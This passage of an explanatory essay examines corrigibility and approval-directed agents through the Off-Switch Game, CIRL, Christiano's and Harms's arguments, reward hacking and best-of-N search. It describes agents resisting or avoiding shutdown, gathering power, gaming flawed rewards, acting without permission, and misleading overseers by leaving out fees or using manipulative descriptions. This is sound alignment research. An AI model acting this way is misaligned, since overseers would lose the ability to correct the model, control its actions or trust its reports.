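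Another participant noted that a person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving their own aims, whereas an imitator is only supposed to get better at imitating the person as they were. This difference is less reassuring for an approval-directed agent. A more capable Arthur can consider actions that Hugh would never have thought of, so it may find new ways to gain resources that Hugh would rate highly.

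### Why uncertainty can make an agent defer

To support his claim about survival, Shah cited *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a mathematical model of a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can carry out a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The model assigns switching off a value of 0.

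Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.8 chance that an action is worth +10 to the human and a 0.2 chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If the robot waits and the human knows which case is real, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

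Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot gains by waiting because the human's decision gives it information. A switch that lightning might trip would offer no such gain, because lightning is no more likely to strike when the action is bad.

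The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can become a disadvantage if the human makes mistakes. The last column of this table covers the case where the human stops every bad action but also stops one good action in ten.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Value of waiting for a human who makes mistakes |
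|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.91 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At a confidence of 0.8, the robot should wait even for the human who makes mistakes. At 0.99, it should act at once and ignore the off switch, because it expects to lose more from a mistaken veto than it gains from a correct one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has a clear task and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

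They also derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × R − |μ| × C

R measures how much more readily the human allows the action as its value rises, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The σ²R term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, and this benefit grows with the robot's uncertainty. The |μ|C term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random.

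In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about what the human wanted. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible.

The model also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where the robot can get information as well as on how well it judges its own uncertainty. It also cites a result by Milli and others that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows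 their orders.

### When the agent is wrong or knows something the overseer doesn't

Uncertainty helps only if the agent is unsure about the right thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this condition. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the family of models behind the Off-Switch Game, a machine tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what that reward is.

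In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the rest, while a safe action is always worth 1. Only the human knows which case is real. One machine in ten has a programming error that flips a sign, so it values the disastrous case at +54. It therefore rates the risky action above the safe one in both cases. Nothing the human tells it about the case can change its decision, so it ignores an order to shut down. The error and the disastrous case coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The most anyone can gain is 2, so the human would be better off without the machine.

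Forcing the machine to obey the shutdown order made it worth having again, with an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty machine avoided the place where the button worked when Carey gave it a way to do so. He argued that people need a shutdown button precisely when their other safeguards have failed, so a button that works only if the machine's beliefs about human values are sound is a poor safeguard.

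Even a machine with no errors may have a reason not to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants an assistant to run code that will delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

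| Operating system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the person should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, because on the wrong system the old code does little harm while the new code crashes the computer. So the assistant runs old-system code without giving the person a chance to stop it, even though it wants exactly what the person wants and the person is perfectly rational.

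Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without doing worse if the person knows everything it knows. If the person still lacks some of that knowledge, giving them more information can, surprisingly, make the assistant defer less. This is a problem for controlling a very knowledgeable machine through its goal of helping.

These results describe machines that act on their own estimate of what is good for a person. Arthur instead acts on Hugh's ratings of its actions, including acting without permission. In the file-deletion case, Hugh might be willing to give up 0.75 on average so that Arthur always asks, and could therefore rate asking highly. Arthur would then ask even if it was certain that the code would work. Uncertainty about Hugh's ratings might give it further reasons to ask, but it would defer without them.

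### Christiano's claim that stability is inherited

Christiano made much the same distinction in a 2017 essay also called *Corrigibility*. He wanted AI systems that help people to correct mistakes, stay informed and remain in control of their resources. He called all of this "corrigible", a word earlier writers had mostly used for narrower behaviour such as respecting an off switch. He claimed that an act-based agent, a type that includes approval-directed agents, would be corrigible "if we want it to be". Such an agent needs no new evidence or carefully balanced rewards to make it obey, as in the earlier case of Hugh telling Arthur to switch off.

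Christiano applied the same reasoning to an agent's goals. Soares and colleagues had argued that almost all rational agents have a reason to protect their goals from change. Christiano considered act-based agents an exception, because they protect their goals only as much as the overseer thinks they should. If Hugh wants to be able to change Arthur's goals next year, Arthur will leave them open to change. If Hugh wants Arthur to guard them against hackers, it will do that.

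Christiano expected the same of any successors an agent might build. An agent generally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so a mistake in those preferences will persist. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if it knows them only roughly, because it can tell that the overseer would want the rough version improved. He compared corrigible systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, who tends to slide back to the bottom after a small misstep.

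Christiano thought an agent would need only a vague understanding of people to predict that they want the off button to work, just as it would to predict that they don't want to be killed. He expected agents to get better at such predictions as they became smarter. He accepted that a learned predictor could still fail in unfamiliar conditions and thought developers would have to deal with this separately.

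In the same essay, Christiano warned against relying on an agent that shares its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means of serving them, because a slight difference in values could turn the two into adversaries. For example, if Arthur wants the fund to survive for its own sake, it may let Hugh correct it for years because he manages the library well, and then resist him the first time they disagree about the fund. Christiano thought CIRL had the same weakness, because a machine's method of inferring values would inevitably be somewhat wrong. Carey's sign error is an extreme example of such a mistake.

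### Preferences on reflection

An agent could follow the preferences its overseer states now or those he would state after long thought. In a 2019 discussion, Christiano explained that he meant preferences "on reflection". These are short-term because they concern the near future, but they are what the person would want after thinking for a long time. In chess, a player's short-term preference on reflection is for the move that gives the best chance of winning, which may not be the move that looks best at a glance.

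One participant worried that an agent serving short-term preferences would feed people sweets, because people like the taste and avoid sweets only for long-term reasons. Christiano replied that he would rank near-future events largely by their later consequences, and that by short-term preferences he meant preferences for things like control, knowledge and resources. On this account, the preferences that an act-based agent serves include the overseer's long-range goals.

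Wei Dai also pointed out that a corrigible machine, as Soares and colleagues use the term, shuts down when someone presses the button. An agent that follows Hugh's considered preferences might decide, rightly or wrongly, that he would want it to keep running if he thought about it for longer. It would then resist his actual attempt to stop it.

Christiano agreed that people might sometimes prefer, on reflection, an agent that is not corrigible. He suggested that designers might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, as a safeguard against errors. He hoped that an agent without this safeguard would either be corrigible or do something that people would prefer on reflection. An agent that did neither would be making a predictable mistake about their preferences, which a smart enough agent might avoid.

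Wei Dai thought this left out two requirements. The agent would have to learn the right way to extend a person's thinking, and it would have to start from the right person's real state of mind. Christiano replied that the agent still has to be trying to do the right thing, and that the main way such a plan would fail seemed to be that the agent wasn't trying to.

Whether Arthur follows the ratings Hugh gives today or the ones he would give after long thought affects how safe a borrowed goal is. Hugh can stop Arthur by changing his mind if it follows today's ratings, but it will repeat Hugh's hasty mistakes. Arthur can avoid those mistakes by following the more considered ratings, but then Hugh can no longer be sure that pressing the button will work.

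### Harms's objection

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees with Christiano that corrigibility is a promising aim. But in 2024 he argued that it will not emerge from satisfying people's immediate preferences, because most of those preferences have nothing to do with correction. Someone who asks a robot for coffee mostly wants coffee. According to Harms, if the robot could cure cancer instead, it would, because the person would prefer a cure to a coffee. Harms does not consider this robot corrigible, even though the result is welcome, because it disobeys whenever something else would please its owner more.

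He was more worried about early systems that have learned only rough signs of what people want, such as praise or a smile. Such a system might recognise that refusing to switch off would do badly on some of these signs and still refuse, because it expected to do very well on the others. Staying under control would be one strategy for satisfying preferences, and it would compete with gaining power and resources.

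A fixed penalty in Hugh's ratings for disobeying an order to switch off would fail in the same way as the one for breaking the promise to the library's donor. Hugh would instead have to rate disobedience below every other option, and Arthur would have to predict this correctly.

Christiano's claim still holds, because he said only that an agent would be corrigible if people wanted it to be. Harms's examples show how firmly they would have to want it. Harms also asked what would happen if people didn't want to stay informed, perhaps because they were fighting a battle or didn't care to hear about every broken vase at home. An agent that served these preferences would stop reporting to them, and they might miss something they would have wanted to correct.

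Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose an alternative in which corrigibility is the agent's only goal. They would train models whose overriding objective is to help designated people guide, correct and control them. Such an agent would fetch coffee because the person in charge had asked for it, so it would not weigh an order to stop against the value of the coffee. It would also try to keep that person informed, even without being asked.

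This design gives the agent a goal of its own, though one about its relationship with its overseer. The agent would abandon the library fund for the mobile library when Hugh did, but it might resist if Hugh no longer wanted to be able to correct it. An agent that followed only his ratings would accept that change too.

Harms has found serious faults in his own proposal. His mathematical definition of human power would in some cases have rewarded an agent for ruining the world, and he withdrew it except as a cautionary tale. He also came to doubt that nearly corrigible agents would easily become fully corrigible, the idea behind Christiano's ravine. A small improvement in behaviour might require a large change to the system, which could introduce new faults. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms for a podcast in October 2025, essentially no one had tested the proposal in practice. The proposal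 is therefore an argument against relying on preferences alone, but not yet a proven replacement.

### Power gathered for the overseer

An agent with a borrowed goal can still become very powerful. Christiano's essay includes acquiring resources among the things a corrigible system should help its user do. If Arthur serves Hugh well for ten years, the library may own half the street, and Arthur may run its accounts, its security and most of its dealings with the town. Arthur will have gathered this property and control for Hugh, but the townspeople may care more about how someone could use it than about whom it was gathered for.

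Suppose Hugh retires and the next director wants to sell the street to a friend at a low price. An Arthur that follows its overseer's ratings will arrange the sale if the new director would rate that highly, whereas one that wanted the library to survive might refuse. Arthur's readiness to switch goals lets Hugh correct it when he is right, but it also makes Arthur obey a corrupt new overseer.

Wei Dai raised this difficulty in 2019. He suggested that people might build machines with fixed goals to protect their values from corruption or manipulation. They might also place more trust in a machine whose values they could check than in one controlled by a distant stranger. He noted that even if people could see exactly what an overseer was thinking, they might only learn why they should not trust that overseer.

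Readers of Christiano's essay noticed a similar problem with promises. If a machine always defers to its owner, it cannot guarantee an agreement that the owner may later want to break. One suggested solution was to have a treaty-enforcing machine answer to a court instead of either party, but someone would then have to build a trustworthy court.

Harms accepts the same consequence for his fully corrigible agent. If its overseer told it to build a biological weapon, it would check repeatedly that the overseer understood the request, and then obey. Harms thinks misuse is probably the greatest flaw of his approach and that only wise and benevolent people should control such an agent. An approval-directed agent needs an equally trustworthy overseer, because the safety of the power it gathers depends on the person whose ratings it follows.

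## Are mistakes in ratings less dangerous than mistakes in a goal?

Mistakes in ratings are in some ways less dangerous than mistakes in a goal, but this advantage shrinks when the overseer rates actions by their distant consequences. Ngo argued in 2020 that ratings have no built-in advantage, because anyone can convert a set of ratings into a reward that makes the same behaviour best. Shah agreed that this conversion is possible, but he thought people make less harmful mistakes when they rate actions than when they write down rewards.

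### Converting ratings into rewards

In symbols, Ngo's conversion is:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

M is the overseer's rating, and s′ is the state that action a leads to. The formula rearranges the definition of the optimal Q-function to give the reward, so M is the optimal Q-function of an agent that receives R.

Suppose Arthur has a handful of grain and γ is 0.9. Hugh rates planting the grain 9 and eating it 4. Eating ends the episode, the series of steps over which an agent collects reward. Planting leads to a ripe field, where Hugh rates harvesting 10 and walking away 1. Either action ends the episode.

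| Action | Hugh's rating | Best rating at the next step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | 9 | 10 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Eating | 4 | None | 4 |
| Harvesting | 10 | None | 10 |
| Walking away | 1 | None | 1 |

Suppose a second agent receives these rewards but never sees Hugh's ratings, and starts with an estimate of 0 for every action. The first time it plants, it gets no reward and hasn't yet learned that a ripe field leads to one, so its estimate for planting stays at 0. It then learns that harvesting brings 10 and, in another episode, that eating brings 4. For now, eating looks better than planting. The next time it plants, it adds 0.9 × 10 to the reward of 0 and raises its estimate to 9. Its estimates for planting and eating now match Hugh's ratings of 9 and 4, and further practice doesn't change them, so both agents plant the grain and harvest it.

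Ngo concluded that one-step training is not inherently safer than ordinary training. If the converted reward favours a dangerous plan, the original ratings favour it too. He thought supporters of one-step training relied on an intuition that scores are safer when they don't depend on what actually happens in the long run, but far-sighted ratings still depend on the overseer's forecasts of the long run.

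He limited the argument to cases where the agent can't influence the training process. He also noted that the conversion can be hard when there are too many possible actions to check.

Shah asked why anyone would want to convert the ratings into rewards. Hugh's rating of 9 shows that planting is worthwhile, but the converted reward of 0 does not, so the second agent has to rediscover this by trial and error. Ngo agreed that one-step training would work better if the overseer did nothing more than convert the ratings. He thought rewards would help only if the overseer also used them to correct earlier judgements, for example by judging a speech after seeing how the audience reacted.

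### What the conversion leaves open

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has studied why agents might seek power, pointed out that the conversion often needs rewards for actions as well as outcomes. Suppose Hugh rates planting by hand 9 and planting by machine 6 because he dislikes the noise. Both lead to the same ripe field, so the formula gives planting by hand a reward of 0 and planting by machine −3. A reward that depended only on the state of the field would be the same for both, so it could not reproduce Hugh's ratings. The usual arguments about instrumental goals concern agents that care about outcomes, and the converted reward may not describe such an agent.

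Turner also argued that the equivalence proves too much, because every way of behaving is optimal for some reward. Suppose Arthur gives each action a random number and always takes the action with the highest number. The formula will produce a reward that makes this behaviour optimal, but we have no reason to expect Arthur to gather power. Turner concluded that anyone arguing about the dangers of ratings has to consider how the overseer arrives at them.

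He had earlier worked with Shah and others on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which gives conditions under which most rewards favour actions that keep more options open. Foresight matters to this result. In one example, moving right is best under more of the possible rewards than moving left, but the two moves are equally likely to be best when the agent counts only immediate reward (γ = 0).

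Turner later compared scores for outcomes with scores for actions. For example, suppose an agent either shuts down or carries on, then presses a button twice, choosing between two buttons each time. If it shuts down, the buttons do nothing, so there is only one outcome. If it carries on, the four possible sequences of presses lead to four different outcomes. If we assign values to the five outcomes at random, then four times out of five the best outcome requires carrying on. But if we assign random values to sequences of actions, each choice is best half the time, because four sequences begin with shutting down and four with carrying on.

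Ratings are scores for actions, but Hugh doesn't choose them at random. If he has a favourite among the five outcomes and rates the first action by whether it can lead there, he will usually prefer Arthur to carry on. His far-sighted ratings then favour survival as strongly as scores for outcomes do. Turner's replies show only that the equivalence alone is no evidence of danger, not that far-sighted ratings are safe.

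Turner has since called his comparison correct but practically irrelevant to alignment. He wrote that trained agents do not behave optimally and that the reward used in training is not the same as the agent's goal.

### How small errors in a reward become large ones

Shah defended one-step training mainly by arguing that small errors in a reward can favour catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in ratings are unlikely to. Most simple rewards favour pursuing instrumental goals such as survival and resources, but he thought ratings almost never do so unless the overseer thinks the agent should pursue those goals. His claim was about which behaviour the scores favour, and it doesn't establish which of several possible motives an agent acquires in training.

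His example was a well-known experiment with a boat-racing game. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the designers wanted the boat to complete laps quickly and rewarded it for hitting targets along the way. The boat learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without completing the lap.

Suppose a boat in a race earns 100 points for finishing and 10 for passing each of the course's five targets. If it races properly, it earns 150. If it can circle past three of the targets as often as it likes, it earns 30 points per circle and has 180 after six. The designer's mistake was small, because passing targets usually does indicate progress, but the behaviour that earns the most points is useless.

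Shah argued that this would not have happened if a person had rated the boat's actions, because the person would not have approved of going round in circles. He mostly accepted that a person giving out rewards would have withheld them too, but thought that people are better at rating actions than at giving rewards. His argument also assumes that the overseer is thinking about the race. If Hugh instead rated each turn of the wheel by the final score he expected, he would rate circling highly.

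Marklund and colleagues show how sensitive an agent can be to errors in its reward. In their example, an agent waits in a starting state, loses 1 point in a middle state, and reaches a valuable goal before returning to the start. If the goal is worth 100 points and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the starting state, a full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step.

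Now suppose the designer gives the middle state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. The agent can collect 5 points per step by staying there, compared with about 1.03 for going round. So it stays forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible. Marklund and colleagues proved that mixing a state's reward with its long-range value, even to a slight, fixed degree, has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

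The same mistake could make an agent avoid shutting down even when people want it to shut down. If the agent earns points for each step towards shutting down, it may keep taking such steps without ever finishing. It would do this to collect more points, even though staying on was never useful for the original goal.

This matters for far-sighted ratings because they also contain long-range value. Marklund and colleagues found that when people compare single steps and take the future into account, a common method of learning rewards from their choices can learn how valuable each state is in the long run and mistake this for the reward. They describe an experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. People rightly saw climbing as progress, so the learned reward for it was high, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely to collect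 that reward.

An approval-directed agent takes the action with the highest rating at each step, rather than adding up its ratings in this way. At the top of the ladder, it would go for the key if the overseer rated that above staying put. Suppose Hugh rates each step on the shortest way home 0 and each step of circling the block −0.5. If he feels generous one day and adds 1 to every rating, Arthur still goes home, because 1 is higher than 0.5. But an agent that treated these ratings as rewards would get a higher total by circling forever, at 0.5 per step, than by going home and ending the episode.

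Knox and colleagues tested this difference in small grid worlds. One agent took the highest-rated action at each step, while a second treated the same learned ratings as rewards and maximised their total. They hypothesised that the second agent would avoid finishing if it could earn a positive total by returning to where it started, and would try to finish if every such loop had a negative total. The two agents' results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of these fitted the hypothesis. The second agent sometimes did better, when its bias towards or against finishing happened to suit the task.

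These results support a narrow version of Shah's claim. The same error can be harmless in a rating and serious in a reward, because an agent that adds up its scores over time can gain by repeating an action that should only be a means to an end. But in most of the runs, it made no difference whether the error was in a rating or a reward, and the experiment did not test errors in the overseer's own forecasts.

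### The dispute about berries

Ngo challenged Shah with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the agent receives a reward for each berry, it has a reason to seek more land and to avoid being switched off. An overseer might instead rate each action by how many berries he expects it to produce. If he predicts correctly, he will rate those same steps highly, and the agent will learn to take them.

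Ngo expected Shah to reply that this is no longer a simple way of rating, because the overseer has to make complicated predictions. But Ngo thought such predictions were necessary to train a competent agent. He argued that the safety of most possible ways of rating actions is no help if none of the safe ones describe the behaviour people want.

Shah answered that when the overseer sees the agent trying to take over the world to collect more berries, he will disapprove, and the agent will stop. This overseer must want not only a large harvest but also, for example, to stop the agent from taking his neighbours' farms. When he rates a particular action, he can consider anything he cares about, including things that a reward written in advance may leave out because nobody thought of them.

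Ngo did not think this was special to ratings, because an overseer who notices the agent gaining power without permission can also penalise it through the reward. Ngo accepted that one-step training forces the overseer to keep watching, which makes him more likely to notice a mistake, but an overseer could watch just as carefully during ordinary training. Ngo thought one-step training might be useful as a commitment to pay attention, though he doubted that anyone would put in the effort to predict the results of every action.

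Turner thought the two methods were less alike. He compared an agent that maximises a reward for Turner having a fun day with one that takes the actions he thinks will lead to a fun adventure. He expected the first agent to take over the world, because its reward would capture his idea of fun imperfectly. The second agent might pursue some instrumental goals, since Turner would not approve of actions that broke the agent. But to follow a dangerous plan, it would need his approval at many separate steps, and those judgements would have to fit together. He thought this was possible but was not convinced it would happen.

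Ngo replied that the same aim would connect all the judgements, because Turner would be judging every action by whether it leads to a fun adventure.

Suppose a takeover requires five steps, and Hugh has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving each one. If his mistakes are independent, the chance that he approves all five is 1 in 100,000. But he might approve every step for the same reason, such as a false belief that the agent will give back the land after the harvest. If there is a 10% chance that he holds this belief, the chance of a takeover could also be 10%.

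Each step may also look reasonable. The agent might lease a field, drill a well, buy the road to the market and hire guards for the crop. Hugh could approve of each step because it increases the harvest, and only realise later that nobody else can sell berries. Far-sighted ratings connect the steps of a harmful plan, but they might also help Hugh see where the steps are leading early enough to reject the first one.

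Turner later said that he had been thinking of agents that reason short-sightedly, while Ngo had been discussing a method of training. This explains part of their disagreement. If Arthur thinks only about how Hugh would rate its current action, Hugh still has to supply the rest of the plan through his ratings. But if Arthur has learned to plan ahead, it may put the steps together even when Hugh doesn't see how they are connected.

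### Errors that spread from one judgement to the next

Demski thought Shah's claim gave a useful test for one-step training: small errors in the scores should be unlikely to cause huge errors in the results. He considered an imaginary overseer who answers a question by passing parts of it to copies of himself, who can consult further copies. An agent that learns to imitate these answers may still be safe if its errors on different questions are independent. But if it reaches one wrong conclusion about what people value and uses it in many other answers, the error spreads. Demski thought this would be dangerous in the same way as ordinary training on long-term rewards, and he was not sure how to define one-step training to exclude it.

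Far-sighted ratings can spread errors in a similar way. In the grain example, suppose Hugh believes harvesting is worth 20 instead of 10. He will then rate planting 18 instead of 9, even if he knows exactly how planting works. With a γ of 0.9, only about 0.5% of an error about an event 50 steps away carries into today's rating, but with a γ of 0.99, about 61% does. So the more an overseer cares about the distant future, the more his mistakes about it affect today's ratings.

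By contrast, suppose Hugh misreads the label on a sack and approves of planting the wrong seed. If he rates the next day's actions correctly, he may tell Arthur to dig it up. An isolated mistake leads to one bad action, and later ratings can correct it unless the damage is permanent. But if Hugh had a false belief about the climate, his ratings for planting, watering and digging would all mislead Arthur.

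Ngo also thought we should judge the size of an error by looking at the process that produces the ratings, since a small mistake there can change a great many of them. Hugh's belief about the climate is a large error if we count the situations in which he gives a wrong rating, because it affects thousands of them. But it may come from one wrong number in a forecast. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has similarly argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors. A system trained on their feedback can learn these errors, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out.

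### Failing by doing too little

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". Suppose the overseer, Hugh, feels apathetic and barely looks at the actions he rates. Christiano thought the agent, Arthur, would then behave half-heartedly, and that Hugh would soon notice unless he had deliberately approved of actions that hid the problem. A machine with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, might work against its users and conceal what it was doing.

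He thought simple misunderstandings would also leave Arthur inert, because Arthur has no other aim to pursue if it cannot work out what Hugh approves of. Hugh could avoid deeper misunderstandings by giving a high rating to consulting him. If Arthur turns out to be cleverer than Hugh expected, it can't use all of its intelligence, but designers could fix this by trial and error.

*Act based agents* compares the correct behaviour to the bottom of a huge crater. An agent that starts anywhere inside it might misunderstand many of its user's preferences, but it would still know to ask what to do and to avoid manipulating the user. Christiano expected these habits to lead the agent to the right behaviour eventually, so a designer would only have to start it somewhere in the crater.

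This argument is more convincing for careless ratings than for confident but mistaken ones. Suppose Hugh has carefully studied a fertiliser and wrongly concluded that it is harmless to the river. He will give high ratings to buying it and spreading it over every field. Arthur will work hard to carry out this plan, and its behaviour will not look like a breakdown. Asking Hugh for advice would not help, because he would recommend the same plan.

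Even inaction may be dangerous. An idle farm robot does little harm, but a robot maintaining a dam could cause a flood by putting off repairs. Christiano's point about concealment still applies, however. If Hugh would want to know that the river is polluted, Arthur has reason to tell him, whereas a machine whose only goal was a large harvest might have reason to hide the pollution.

Christiano also described a less graceful failure, in which the designers accidentally specify the wrong overseer. If that overseer were intelligent, it might approve only of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, so that he would not correct the mistake. Christiano thought this was unlikely, because a failed attempt to describe Hugh would probably not describe another equally intelligent overseer.

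### Searching for the highest estimated rating

Wei Dai raised a different concern in 2019. He thought approval-directed agents might be much riskier than agents that imitate people, because an approval-directed agent searches for the action with the highest estimated rating. This search could find harmful actions that Hugh would mistakenly approve of, as well as actions for which Arthur wrongly predicts what Hugh would say.

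Shah asked whether imitation would have the same problem, since people's behaviour may also be unsafe and a machine may predict it wrongly. Wei Dai answered that people search less thoroughly. They usually consider a limited range of ordinary actions, and their judgement may be reliable within that range. An imitator would tend to stay within that range too, while an approval-directed agent might look far outside it.

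Suppose one action in a thousand is worthless, but Arthur estimates its rating at 12. Arthur estimates every other rating correctly, and the highest of these is 10. The average error is only 0.012, but Arthur chooses a worthless action whenever it finds one.

| Actions Arthur considers | Chance that it picks a worthless one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Researchers have studied this effect in best-of-N, a method in which a language model writes N answers, a second model predicts how good each one is, and the system returns the answer with the highest predicted score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this method can work well for a suitable N but suffers from reward hacking when N is large. In an experiment with mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the predicted scores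 kept rising.

More searching does not always reduce true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possibilities as searching increases: true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. When it rises and then falls, the best amount of searching is where quality peaks, but that point is difficult to find if the flawed score is the only available measure of quality.

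Huang and colleagues also proposed a more cautious method, which limits how far the system can depart from the original model's usual answers. They proved that its performance does not deteriorate as N increases. The limit resembles Wei Dai's suggestion that people stay safe by considering only a limited range of actions. But the method can find good answers only if the original model produces them often enough.

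In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judged answers by how often they win a direct comparison. They found that best-of-N was still open to reward hacking by this measure. They also designed a variant that provably avoids reward hacking, but Arthur's original rule lacks its safeguard.

Christiano anticipated part of the problem. He accepted that an agent trying to maximise Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. He proposed that Hugh rate the internal steps by which Arthur chooses an action. If Hugh would disapprove of a search for his mistakes, Arthur would not carry it out. One reader objected that this only moves the problem, because Hugh might also make mistakes in rating the internal steps.

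Another participant in the 2020 discussion suggested that the danger depends on the rating scale. If Arthur can easily get the highest possible rating in an ordinary situation, it has no reason to look for anything stranger. But if the scale has no upper limit, or the highest rating is hard to get, a complete search might find actions that amount to taking over the world. An overseer who rates by long-range value may use such a scale, since he can usually imagine a better future than the one he expects.

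### When ratings are long-range forecasts

A mathematical result limits the harm that small errors can do in far-sighted ratings. Suppose Hugh's estimate of how valuable each situation is differs from the true value by at most ε. An agent that chooses the best action according to these estimates can lose value over the long run compared with the best possible behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the limit that Singh and Yee proved in 1994:

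greatest possible loss = 2γε / (1 − γ)

The loss can be up to 18 times the original error at a γ of 0.9, and up to 198 times at 0.99. The survey calls this limit pessimistic but finite. It becomes less reassuring as γ approaches 1, because small errors can cause large losses for an overseer who cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

Suppose Arthur has a ripe crop, harvesting it now is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. Waiting a week to harvest is worth 9. But Hugh overestimates the value of having a ripe crop next week by 0.6, and underestimates the value of having an empty field by the same amount. He rates waiting at 9.54 (0.9 × 10.6) and harvesting at 9.46 (10 − 0.9 × 0.6), so Arthur waits. If Hugh makes the same mistake every week, Arthur never harvests the crop, and errors of 0.6 lead to a loss of 10.

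In this example, Arthur fails even though it never adds up its ratings. Taking the highest-rated action prevents some of the problems Marklund and colleagues describe, but doesn't protect against a forecast that is wrong in the same way every time. Shah would expect Hugh to notice the unharvested crop and change his ratings, which is plausible when the delay is a few weeks.

The limit also requires the errors to be small in every situation, not just on average. Wei Dai worries that a search will find the exceptions, and these may be more common in forecasts of the distant future, where the overseer has less experience.

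Shah's claim is strongest when the overseer can recognise a bad action as it happens, as with the boat. It is weaker when a rating depends on a forecast that nobody can check for decades. If Hugh is wrong about whether an investment will keep the library open in 20 years, he may see nothing wrong with Arthur's actions until the money has gone. He can still correct Arthur more easily than he could correct a machine with its own goal, but he must first discover the mistake, and Arthur must not have influenced his judgement.

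## Do the overseer's goals give the agent reasons to influence the overseer?

An overseer's goals can give an approval-directed agent reasons to influence the overseer, and one-step training removes only some of those reasons. Everything Arthur, the agent, does depends on the ratings it expects from Hugh, its overseer, so it can benefit from changing how Hugh rates. It might make its current action look better than it is, act now to get higher ratings later, or influence the forecasts on which the ratings are based. Hugh might also want Arthur to restrict what he or other people can do in the future. If the designers specified the wrong overseer, that overseer might want Arthur to deceive Hugh.

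### Making the current action look good

Suppose Hugh reads a one-page summary of each investment before rating it. He would rate one investment at 62 after a frank summary and at 70 after a summary that leaves out the fees. If Arthur proposes the investment and writes the summary in a single step, it gets the higher rating by leaving out the fees. One-step training does not prevent this, because the whole gain is in the rating for that step.

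Farquhar and colleagues, whose MONA method combines one-step training with far-sighted ratings, call this single-step reward hacking and accept that MONA cannot solve it. Their example is a chatbot that tells users what they already believe instead of the truth. They suggest that an agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. An explanation may help Hugh understand an unfamiliar plan, but it gives Arthur a chance to mislead him.

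Hugh is easier to mislead when he rates actions by their long-term effects. He can find a mistake at once if he only checks whether the figures in a summary add up, but to judge the library fund's chances over 20 years, he has to rely on claims he can't check for a long time.

Christiano's original definition offers some protection, because Arthur is supposed to predict how Hugh would rate an action if Hugh considered it at length. With enough time, Hugh might notice that the summary leaves out the fees, and then hiding them wouldn't raise his rating. But he might also miss the omission, and if Arthur was trained on ratings Hugh gave after reading summaries, it may have learned that summaries without fees get higher ratings.

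One reader of Christiano's essay imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate Hugh, the overseer. The computer would show the simulated Hugh a description of every available action, and Arthur, the agent, would take the action that the simulated Hugh rated highest. The reader expected this search to find an action whose description brainwashed the simulated Hugh into approving. Another participant replied that the harm would come from reading the description, so the action itself need not have bad consequences. Even so, Hugh would have no reason to trust an action that Arthur chose because its description was hypnotic.

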